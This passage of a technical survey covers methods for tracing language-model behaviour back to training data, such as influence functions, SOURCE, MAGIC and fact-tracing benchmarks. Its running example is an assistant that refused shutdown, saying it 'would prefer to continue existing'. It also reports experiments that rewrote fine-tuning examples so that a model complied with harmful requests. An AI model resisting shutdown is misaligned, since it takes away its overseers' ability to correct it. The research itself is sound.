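For this reason, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a different target. Training on a dataset amounts to drawing one model at random from a distribution of possible models. *Distributional* attribution predicts how deleting an example would change that distribution. The change can be described as a shift in the mean or variance of the measurement, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

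These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. In a second experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose images of digits to remove so that a network's results would vary less, and the results did vary less after retraining without those images.

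They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Even a method that accurately predicts the distribution of outcomes across retraining runs may correlate poorly with individual runs. The LDS partly avoids this noise by removing many examples at once and, in most versions, averaging over runs. In their terms, the LDS tests predictions of the mean, so it would miss an example that affects only the variance.

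This explains how a good method could fail a leave-one-out test, but it doesn't show that any particular method is good. It also changes the question. For the assistant that declined to be shut down, a distributional answer would describe how models trained on such data tend to respond, but a developer investigating a deployed model usually wants to know about that specific model.

### Following the training run

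SOURCE and MAGIC estimate influence from the course of training instead of treating the final model as a minimum. Both build on unrolled differentiation. Extra weight on an example at one step shifts the parameters slightly, and every later step of gradient descent multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian for that step's examples. Tracking the shift exactly requires storing the parameters from every step. The largest use of unrolled differentiation that Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of in 2024 was on a model with 300,000 parameters.

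The SOURCE method divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over K steps with learning rate η, a shift in the parameters along a direction with curvature σ shrinks by a factor of e^(−ηKσ). With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the shift almost disappears if the curvature is 1, but about 90 per cent of it remains if the curvature is 0.01. Later training therefore erases most of an early example's effect in high-curvature directions but preserves most of it in low-curvature ones.

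Within a segment, SOURCE multiplies an example's gradient in each direction by (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. This behaves much like the factor in a damped influence function, 1/(σ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK), so longer training corresponds to less damping. For a curvature of 0.01 in the example above, the two expressions give 9.5 and 9.1, while an undamped influence function gives 100. With only one segment, SOURCE is therefore roughly a damped influence function.

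By treating pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments, SOURCE can also estimate how much of a pretraining text's effect remains after fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues could not estimate this for the shutdown response.

SOURCE, a method from Bae, Lin and colleagues, predicted the effects of removing groups of training examples better than earlier methods, particularly when training had stopped early or had several stages. They tested it on models with up to 120 million parameters. They used six saved versions of each model, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC.

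MAGIC removes the noise between runs by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same model. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact derivative of the query measurement with respect to each example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this one derivative gives a prediction for every possible deletion.

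When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random sets of 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes from retraining, whereas the predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude.

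The effects of removing data are therefore predictable, at least for small deletions in a single fixed run, so much of the weakness of earlier methods must come from their approximations. Testing predictions for one particular run somewhat favours MAGIC, because only MAGIC uses every step of that run.

MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from the original data, and its accuracy falls when deletions reach 20 per cent. It also requires training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. A few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

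The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single query about the image classifier took 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. But a hundred queries take MAGIC a hundred times as long, while the other two take roughly the same time as they do for one. If a model cost a million dollars to pretrain, one query about its pretraining data would cost three to five million dollars.

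Methods that follow the training run can also model it incorrectly. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced much of the error in one efficient method to its treatment of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The method assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The researchers corrected for this in a method called AdamW-influence. They tested it by removing an example from a single training step, replaying the rest of the run and measuring the change in loss.

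| Model | Step size | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last two columns give rank correlations with the measured changes. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. In tests on small image networks, this error grew with the step size and the number of training steps after the example. If the same holds for pretraining, the influence of documents seen early in a long run will be the hardest to estimate.

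### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues compared three changes to training examples: deleting them, giving them more weight, and replacing their text. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on responses to 300 such questions, for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

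They took the 2.5 per cent of examples with the highest scores and the 2.5 per cent with the lowest. For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the responses with ones that either declined to answer or encouraged answering. They made the same changes to random examples for comparison. Every run used the same starting model and data order.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent trend. Rewriting the same examples moved abstention in the intended direction, and the effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

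They found a similar contrast when they studied how OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, refuses harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The model scored 0.841 after ordinary fine-tuning. The highest-ranked examples are those that should support refusal.

| Change to the examples | Highest-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
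| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that should support refusal made the model slightly less safe, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting them so that they complied had by far the largest effect. On another set of harmful requests, however, this had almost no advantage over rewriting random examples. The score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with the highest-ranked examples and to 0.346 with random ones.

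These results still don't show that influence scores predict the effects of retraining. Rewriting a response changes the example's gradient, so the original score doesn't predict the effect of the rewrite, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking is useful for finding questions where a new response will change the target behaviour, but the old responses may have contributed little to that behaviour. Deletion may also have had little effect because many other examples teach the model to decline, so it can learn to do so without the 2.5 per cent that ranked highest.

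A ranking can therefore be useful for finding good places to edit without identifying what caused the behaviour, but whether the ranking is syntactically biased depends on that cause. For example, one abstention query asks how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, and one high-scoring training example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Both responses begin "I cannot provide". This overlap is a bias only if the phrase played no part in teaching the model to decline.

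The rewriting experiment can't show whether it did, because the new responses differed in both wording and meaning. Separating the two effects would take at least two more training runs, one with refusals that avoid the phrase and one with responses that keep the phrase but then answer the question.

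## How shared wording raises an influence score

An influence score multiplies the query's gradient by the training text's gradient. In a linear layer, that product breaks down into comparisons between individual tokens. This is partly why a refusal in the training data that begins "I cannot provide" can score highly when the query is another refusal with the same opening.

### Comparing two texts token by token

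Recall that a text's gradient for a layer is the sum of one product δuᵀ per token, where u is the layer's input (the activation) and δ is the loss gradient at its output (the output error). With s for the query's tokens and t for the training text's tokens, the two gradients are:

Σₛ δₛuₛᵀ and Σₜ δₜuₜᵀ

The dot product of two matrices multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For one pair of tokens, the entry in row i and column j contributes δₛ[i] uₛ[j] × δₜ[i] uₜ[j]. The terms in i and the terms in j can be summed separately, so the whole dot product is:

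Σₛ Σₜ (uₛ·uₜ) × (δₛ·δₜ)

The first factor is the activation similarity, which is high if the model's internal state is similar at the two positions. The second is the error similarity, which is positive if the layer's output should change in a similar way at both positions. If the query's behaviour is the log-probability of a response, a positive product indicates that training on the token raises that log-probability.

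*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls this well-known identity the "ghost dot-product" and uses it to compare gradients without constructing them. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) and *AlphaToken* (2026), which values individual response tokens, use it for the same purpose. The worked examples below apply the identity to shared words, and their numbers come from algebra, not experiments.

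There is experimental evidence that shared words raise the first factor. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal representations of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. At every depth, the original was sometimes closer to the sentence with similar words than to the paraphrase, though less often in later layers. They averaged over whole sentences or used the last token, and they did not study influence functions, so their result supports only this part of the mechanism.

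### Three equally likely words

The second factor depends on exact words most directly in the output layer, which produces the logits. Suppose the model has just read "The captain refused to leave the" and gives "ship", "vessel" and "horse" a probability of 1/3 each. The output error is the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the correct word:

- If the next word is "ship", the error is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3).
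- If the next word is "vessel", the error is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3).

Two positions that both predict "ship" have an error similarity of 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. If one predicts "ship" and the other "vessel", the similarity is −2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 = −1/3. With an activation similarity of 0.9, the first pair adds 0.6 to the score and the second subtracts 0.3. Pairing "ship" with "horse" would also subtract 0.3, so the output layer's contribution is the same for a synonym as for an unrelated word.

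The negative number is correct in a limited sense, because training the output layer to predict "vessel" here lowers the probability of "ship", which the query measures.

With 50,000 equally likely words, a match has an error similarity of almost 1 and a mismatch has one of only −0.00002. But synonyms usually both have substantial probability. If "ship" and "vessel" each have a probability of 1/2 and "horse" has a probability of 0, the error similarity of "ship" is −1/2 with "vessel" and 0 with "horse", so the synonym scores lower than the unrelated word. All these errors shrink as the model becomes more confident of the correct word.

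### What the curvature correction adds

K-FAC corrects the query's gradient with the inverses of A, the average of uuᵀ, and S, the average of δδᵀ. Without damping, each pair of tokens then contributes:

(uₛᵀA⁻¹uₜ) × (δₛᵀS⁻¹δₜ)

The correction therefore changes each similarity separately. A⁻¹ gives less weight to common activation patterns and more to unusual ones, and S⁻¹ does the same for errors.

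In the output layer, this correction favours rare words. If the model gives a word the same probability p wherever it appears, the corrected error similarity is 1/p − 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. In the three-word example, these are 2 and −1, in the same ratio as before. For a word with a probability of 1/100, a match has a similarity of 99, whereas without the correction the similarity is always below 2. BM25 also gives rare words extra weight, but that weight grows much more slowly, as a logarithm.

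Real models change their predictions from position to position, and with EK-FAC's corrected curvatures, the result also no longer splits exactly into two factors. Damping limits the effect. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature, so a direction with no curvature gets at most 11 times the weight of an average one.

The extra weight on unusual patterns may explain why EK-FAC's top texts for the inflation query contained more of the query's key terms than the top texts by gradient similarity. But overlap doesn't depend on a curvature matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, whose method doesn't use one, also reports that the most influential texts for a small model shared many tokens with the response.

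### Layers further from the output

Below the output layer, synonyms can have similar errors. The output layer stores a list of weights for each word, and the error it passes down is the probability-weighted average of these lists minus the correct word's list. Suppose the lists differ in only two places, where "ship" has (2, 1), "vessel" has (2, −1) and "horse" has (−4, 0). If the three words are equally likely, the average in these places is zero, so the error for each word is its own list with the signs reversed.

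The error similarity of "ship" is then 5 with itself, 3 with "vessel" and −8 with "horse". If the activation similarity is 0.9 in both layers, each pair contributes:

| Words at the two positions | Output layer | Layer below | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" and "ship" | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| "ship" and "vessel" | −0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| "ship" and "horse" | −0.3 | −7.2 | −7.5 |

A text containing "vessel" has a negative influence on the response if the researcher includes only the output layer, and a positive influence if they include only the layer below. The sign changes regardless of the relative size of the two layers' contributions, which is arbitrary here.

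The choice of layers therefore affects how much a method rewards shared words. Grosse and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input and output tracked tokens most closely. Both they and Sindlinger and colleagues left out the output layer, which removes its contribution, but the errors in every other layer still originate there. In the layer below the output layer, an exact match still scored higher than a synonym.

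Kim and colleagues found that gradients depend more on answer format than on task. They excluded the embeddings and output layer from the gradients, so shared answer words could not directly produce the similarity. After correcting for noise, the average cosine similarity was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same kind of format and about 0 for the same task in different kinds. One kind of format included options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 and W to Z, so the similarity did not require identical answer tokens. The gradients came from fine-tuning examples and had no curvature correction, so influence functions on pretraining text may behave differently.

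Examples can also be similar in form without sharing much wording. Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbours of selected examples and found that those chosen by gradients often had a similar structure or kind of answer but few keywords in common. Some groups contained both safety refusals and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. BM25 more often matched unrelated examples because they contained the same instructions. The two inspected only 60 comparisons, all from fine-tuned models, but these show that the token-pair sum can increase with something other than shared vocabulary.

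### Influence through word embeddings

At the opposite extreme, a method from Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) compares only the words that two texts share. They developed it in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* because most researchers at the time computed influence only through a network's last layer, where Yeh and colleagues saw a problem they called cancellation.

If ten examples push a weight up and ten push it down equally hard, the weight hardly moves, so it explains little of what the model learned. But all twenty examples have large gradients for that weight, which inflate the influence scores. Yeh and colleagues measured this cancellation by dividing the total size of the individual updates by the net distance the weights moved.

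In a small network that sorted news stories by topic, this ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients also rose, from 0.035 to 0.23. In the token-pair formula, high activation similarity between almost any two texts would have this effect, because it does little to distinguish them.

They therefore applied the gradient-comparison method TracIn to the word embeddings. An embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each word. This is equivalent to a linear layer whose input is 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else, so the activation similarity is exactly 1 for identical words and 0 for all others. The score becomes a sum over shared words:

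Σ_w g_w · g′_w

Here g_w and g′_w are the two texts' gradients for the embedding of word w. A synonym contributes nothing. Even a shared word may contribute little, because its gradient passes through all the higher layers and depends on context. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" across sentences. The similarity was 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between the first sentence and one containing "not only".

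They tested the method by deleting the most supportive training examples, retraining ten times and measuring the average change in the model's output for the correct class. A more negative change means the method found more important examples. The word-matching method multiplies a TF-IDF score by the similarity of the two examples' output errors. The embedding method here uses only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text.

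| Task | TracIn, last layer | Word matching | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.099 |
| News topics | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.174 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |

Word matching explained much of the embedding method's performance on toxic comments but almost none of it on natural language inference, where a single "not" can reverse the answer. The method's advantage on inference must therefore come from the gradients of the shared words, not from the overlap alone.

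Yeh and colleagues argue that the embedding method can find an influential text that shares no words with the query, because every input contains special start and end tokens whose gradients reflect the meaning of the whole text. To test this, they considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that overlapped least with each test comment. Deleting the comments chosen by the embedding method changed the output by −0.018, compared with −0.006 for those chosen using the last layer. When they removed the start and end tokens and other common words from the embedding method's calculation, the change was 0.003.

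This is a weak answer to the objection. The effect was less than a fifth of the −0.100 that the embedding method achieved without the restriction, and it appeared only when the embeddings were frozen during training. The method was then comparing gradients for weights that training never changed, so it measured similarity rather than influence through those weights. With trainable embeddings, deleting the comments chosen by any of the methods had essentially no effect. Either all the methods missed the influential comments, or comments with few shared words had little influence on these classifiers. If the second is true, a preference for shared words would be accurate in this case.

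Later work also casts doubt on cancellation as a guide to choosing layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30 per cent of examples with the worst influence scores and retrained. The correlation between a layer's cancellation and the resulting accuracy stayed between −0.4 and 0.4. Early and middle attention layers usually worked better than embeddings in the larger models, but in a one-billion-parameter Llama model no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

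Both studies have limited relevance to tracing a single response. Yeh and colleagues tested only classifiers and caution that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text. Vitel and Chhabra tested whether influence scores find bad training examples, which is a different task from finding the source of an output.

### Why very short texts can rank highly

A text's length affects how much one matching word counts. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of size 1, the gradients of matching tokens point in the same direction as the query's gradient, and those of all other tokens point in unrelated directions. The table compares a four-token text containing one match with a 400-token text containing four.

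| How the method combines token gradients | Short text, one match | Long text, four matches |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | 1 | 4 |
| Averages them | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Adds them up, then scales the total to size 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Unit normalisation, which scales every gradient to the same size, gives the short text the higher score because it has few other tokens and the match makes up more of its gradient. The long text would need twelve matches to score higher.

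Sindlinger and colleagues found this pattern. For queries about facts, 22 per cent of the top ten sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned one of the right names. The researchers attribute the result to unit normalisation, which is consistent with the arithmetic, though the percentage would also depend on how common such fragments are in the whole corpus.

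Dropping normalisation causes the opposite problem. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, reports that without normalisation the method often retrieved long, irrelevant texts with large gradients. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also divides by the size of the training gradient to stop such texts from dominating. Averaging over tokens favours short texts even more than normalising does. *LESS* (2024), which selects data for fine-tuning, found that dot products of averaged gradients gave short examples far too much weight and made the selections markedly worse.

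### The words of a single response

Even a perfect influence function would give higher scores to texts that share incidental wording with the query, because the query's gradient, too, is a sum over tokens. The shutdown response includes "I would prefer to continue existing and learning". Only some of its tokens express the refusal, but "continue" and "existing" contribute gradients too. For an 810-million-parameter model, one of the top texts for this query was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

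Kowal and colleagues object to single queries for this reason. A trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can appear in a huge number of different responses, and any one response is a poor sample of them. They add that a standard influence function cannot direct attribution to the level of abstraction the researcher cares about, so it relies too heavily on "the syntactic elements of the prompt".

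The prompt's words affect the score even though the log-probability covers only the response. They shape the activations at every position in the response. In layers below the output, the prompt's tokens also receive backpropagated errors, because the attention layers use them to predict the response.

Suppose the part of the query's gradient that expresses refusal gives text A, a story about a reluctant computer, a score of 1, and the part that comes from the phrase "continue existing" gives text B, the news report, a score of 3. Text B then ranks first. This ranking correctly shows which text did more to make this exact response likely, but it is the wrong explanation for why the model refuses. The problem is the choice of query rather than the formula.

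Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much incidental words affect influence scores. They ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus their influence on an incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". The subtraction cancels most of the effect of the wording the two sentences share. For facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns, this ranking was fairly similar to the one from the correct sentence alone. For reflexives such as "himself", and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, the correct sentence alone was not enough to produce a similar ranking.

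Incidental wording therefore distorts some queries much more than others. The subtraction also requires a wrong answer that is otherwise nearly identical to the right one. This is easy to write for "himself", but not for a paragraph where an assistant explains why it would rather not be shut down.

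## Influence functions against word matching in tracing facts

In most tests of fact tracing, BM25, a word-matching method, does better than influence functions, even though shared words raise influence scores. In these tests, the method receives a fact that a model can state, such as a person's birthplace, and should rank the training documents that state the fact above the others. But the model didn't necessarily learn the fact from a document that states it. Several studies therefore also train on the top-ranked documents, or remove them and retrain, and measure how the model's answer changes.

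### Facts learned in fine-tuning

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for fact tracing in language models. They took Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they express, hid one of the two names in each fact, and fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill the gaps. They then tested facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted the fine-tuning sentences that express a fact as its supporting documents.

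Influence functions with a Hessian took too much computation, so the researchers compared TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training, with BM25 and with the similarity of the model's internal activations. Each method ranked a few hundred candidates: every supporting sentence, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. Using this smaller set left BM25's score unchanged but helped TracIn and the activation method, which had far fewer wrong sentences to rank than in a full search.

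A second test used invented facts. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations had several wordings, so a query often shared few words with its supporting sentences. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for the best version of each method. MRR is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting document, averaged over queries. A method would score 0.5 if that document always came second.

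| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Activation similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |

On invented facts, nearly all of TracIn's top ten sentences were correct, compared with about half of BM25's.

Akyürek and colleagues give two reasons why BM25 did better on real facts. First, the queries and supporting sentences shared many words. Second, mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned some of the facts it got wrong. Fine-tuning on those facts would then have changed the model little and produced small gradients, which they call saturation. The invented facts removed both factors at once, so comparing the results on real and invented facts can't show which mattered more.

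*FASTTRACK* (2024) confirms that BM25 depended on the wording, because paraphrasing the queries about real facts greatly reduced its precision and recall. The paper also found that TracIn tended to retrieve sentences with the same hidden word as the query, probably because predicting the same word produces similar gradients. TracIn therefore matches words too, but often the wrong ones for this task. For example, thousands of people were born in Paris, so matching "Paris" finds mostly irrelevant sentences, while BM25 gives more weight to a person's rare surname.

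### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Their queries were 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt and an answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country" and "USA". A separate model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. In a manual check, it was wrong about 13 per cent of the passages it had accepted and 11 per cent of those it had rejected.

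They measured causal effect with a test they call the tail patch. Starting from the finished model, they took one training step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then averaged these changes over each method's top ten passages.

| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
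| BM25 | 0.69 | 85% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 0.64 | 83% | +0.54% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.25 | 39% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 52% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over twice as much effect on the answer as BM25's. In a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar found also had more effect than those labelled as stating the fact (0.90 per cent against 0.52 per cent).

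The tail patch favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of one training step, which the dot product of two gradients estimates. It also measures what the finished model would learn from training on a passage again, rather than what it learned the first time, so a passage that taught the fact thoroughly may have no further effect. The result is good evidence that stating a fact and affecting an answer are different properties, but weaker evidence that TrackStar found where the model learned the fact.

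The retrieved passages help to explain the difference. For facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten stated the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of the name of one of its two entities. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller models, where most top-ranked sentences named only one of the two entities.

A partial match can still support the answer. When the query was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The name alone may have helped the model guess Addis Ababa. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other results were noise. For the city where Cadillac was founded, for example, the result was about a podcast on comics and 1990s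 nostalgia.

TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts, those that occur at least 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues again suspect saturation, since the model would have learned these facts early and their gradients would be small by the end of training. They also found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with the amount of training. They suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact, although TrackStar may just work better on such models.

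Scores depend heavily on how many candidates a method ranks. TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when it ranked about 300 candidates per fact, but 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million sentences. TracIn's scores in the 2022 benchmark are therefore probably much higher than they would be in a full search.

### Replacing the answers

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that such benchmarks favour word matching because the supporting documents share so many words with the queries. Their remedy was to replace correct answers with wrong ones, although they describe it as paraphrasing. For instance, they changed "Italy" to "Canada" in half of the training examples that had Italy as the answer, including one about where the cheese caciocavallo was created. The fine-tuned model then completed the unseen prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada", and the attribution methods had to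 trace this answer to the altered examples.

The table compares results on this test and on a version of the 2022 benchmark, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. Recall is the share of supporting examples that a method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Recall, older test | Recall, altered answers | MRR, older test | MRR, altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
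| RepSim, activation similarity | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gradient similarity, normalised | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| LESS | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| DataInf | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| EK-FAC | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

BM25 ranked first on recall in the older test and last in the newer one. But the tests use different facts, and the older one has ten supporting examples per fact, while the newer one has about 60 altered examples per substitution on average. With more examples to find, a method is more likely to rank one near the top, which probably explains part of the rise in the other methods' MRR.

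The newer test also involves a different task. No training example contains the claim that Ferrero died in Canada, so BM25 has no such document to find. The model had learned to write "Canada" in place of "Italy", and gradients were better than word matching at finding examples of that substitution.

Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top ten examples and retrained. On the older test, BM25 found five times as many supporting examples as LESS, but removing LESS's choices lowered the Llama model's accuracy more. It stated 30 per cent of the facts correctly without them, compared with 36 per cent without BM25's choices.

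### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

These benchmarks differ in their data, wording and task, so it is hard to tell why a method does well on one and badly on another. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Steven Yu and colleagues introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary these properties separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model could have learned those facts only from the fine-tuning documents.

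In the main task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same value. For example, f7 returns v7 for any number, and both "f7" and "v7" are tokens new to the model. Another language model wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles such as a tutorial, a set of software tests or a cheat sheet. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is". No document about the functions contains the phrase "the output of", and none uses an input from 1 to 100, the range reserved for queries.

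A second version adds one distractor for every document. A distractor for f7 has the query's format but a different function, as in "The output of g7(31) is v7".

The table gives recall for 50 functions. With 10 documents per function, for example, recall is the share of those 10 that the method ranked in its top 10. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | 1 document | 10 documents | 50 documents | 1, with distractors | 10, with distractors | 50, with distractors |
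|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

EK-FAC and TRAK lost recall as the number of documents per function rose, and distractors nearly eliminated what was left. But Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model was trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function and only four times when there were 50. The extra repetition may have made single documents easier to trace.

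A second task teaches rules for sorting objects. One rule sends a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The queries use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties. EK-FAC's recall averaged 0.19, the best of the gradient methods. BM25 scored 1.00 because the queries still contained each rule's own property words, such as "strap".

### Why well-learned tokens count for little

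Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. Write p for the probability that the model gives the correct next token y, pᵢ for the probability of any other token i, and z for the logits, the raw scores that determine these probabilities. The usual loss is −log p. Its derivatives are:

- for the correct token: −(1 − p)
- for any other token i: pᵢ

The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Since p/(1 − p) is the exponential of the correct token's logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the others, this loss equals:

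−z_y + log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

Its derivatives are:

- for the correct token: −1
- for any other token i: pᵢ/(1 − p)

Each derivative of the usual loss is therefore (1 − p) times the corresponding derivative of the negative log-odds. The chain rule carries the same factor through to the parameters:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of the token. In the earlier example, "ship", "vessel" and "horse" were equally likely and "ship" was correct. The usual loss gave an output error of (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), while the log-odds give (−1, 1/2, 1/2). If training raises the probability of "ship" to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the usual error shrinks to (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), while the log-odds error doesn't change.

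This is a problem for fact tracing because a model that has learned a fact assigns high probability to the tokens that state it. If a 240-token document contains a one-token answer five times, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.98 and every other token a probability of 0.5, the factors for the five answer tokens add up to 0.1 and those for the other 235 add up to 117.5. The answer tokens therefore supply less than a thousandth of the total. Saturation in the earlier benchmarks has the same cause.

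The curvature correction can partly make up for this. In a choice between two tokens, each prediction contributes curvature proportional to p(1 − p) to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. In a direction that only this prediction affects, dividing the gradient's factor of (1 − p) by p(1 − p) leaves 1/p, which doesn't vanish. Damping weakens the effect, because as a prediction becomes more confident, its curvature soon falls far below the damping constant. Yu and colleagues used almost no damping for EK-FAC, which may be one reason it found far more documents than gradient similarity.

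### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues first replaced the training documents' usual gradients with log-odds gradients, without changing the curvature matrix. They then scored each document by averaging its ten highest token scores instead of all of them. With 50 documents per function and distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

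The table gives recall before and after both repairs, averaged over different numbers of documents.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
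| BM25, no repair | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all three settings, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity. TrackStar gained little when there were distractors, possibly because its unit normalisation favours short texts.

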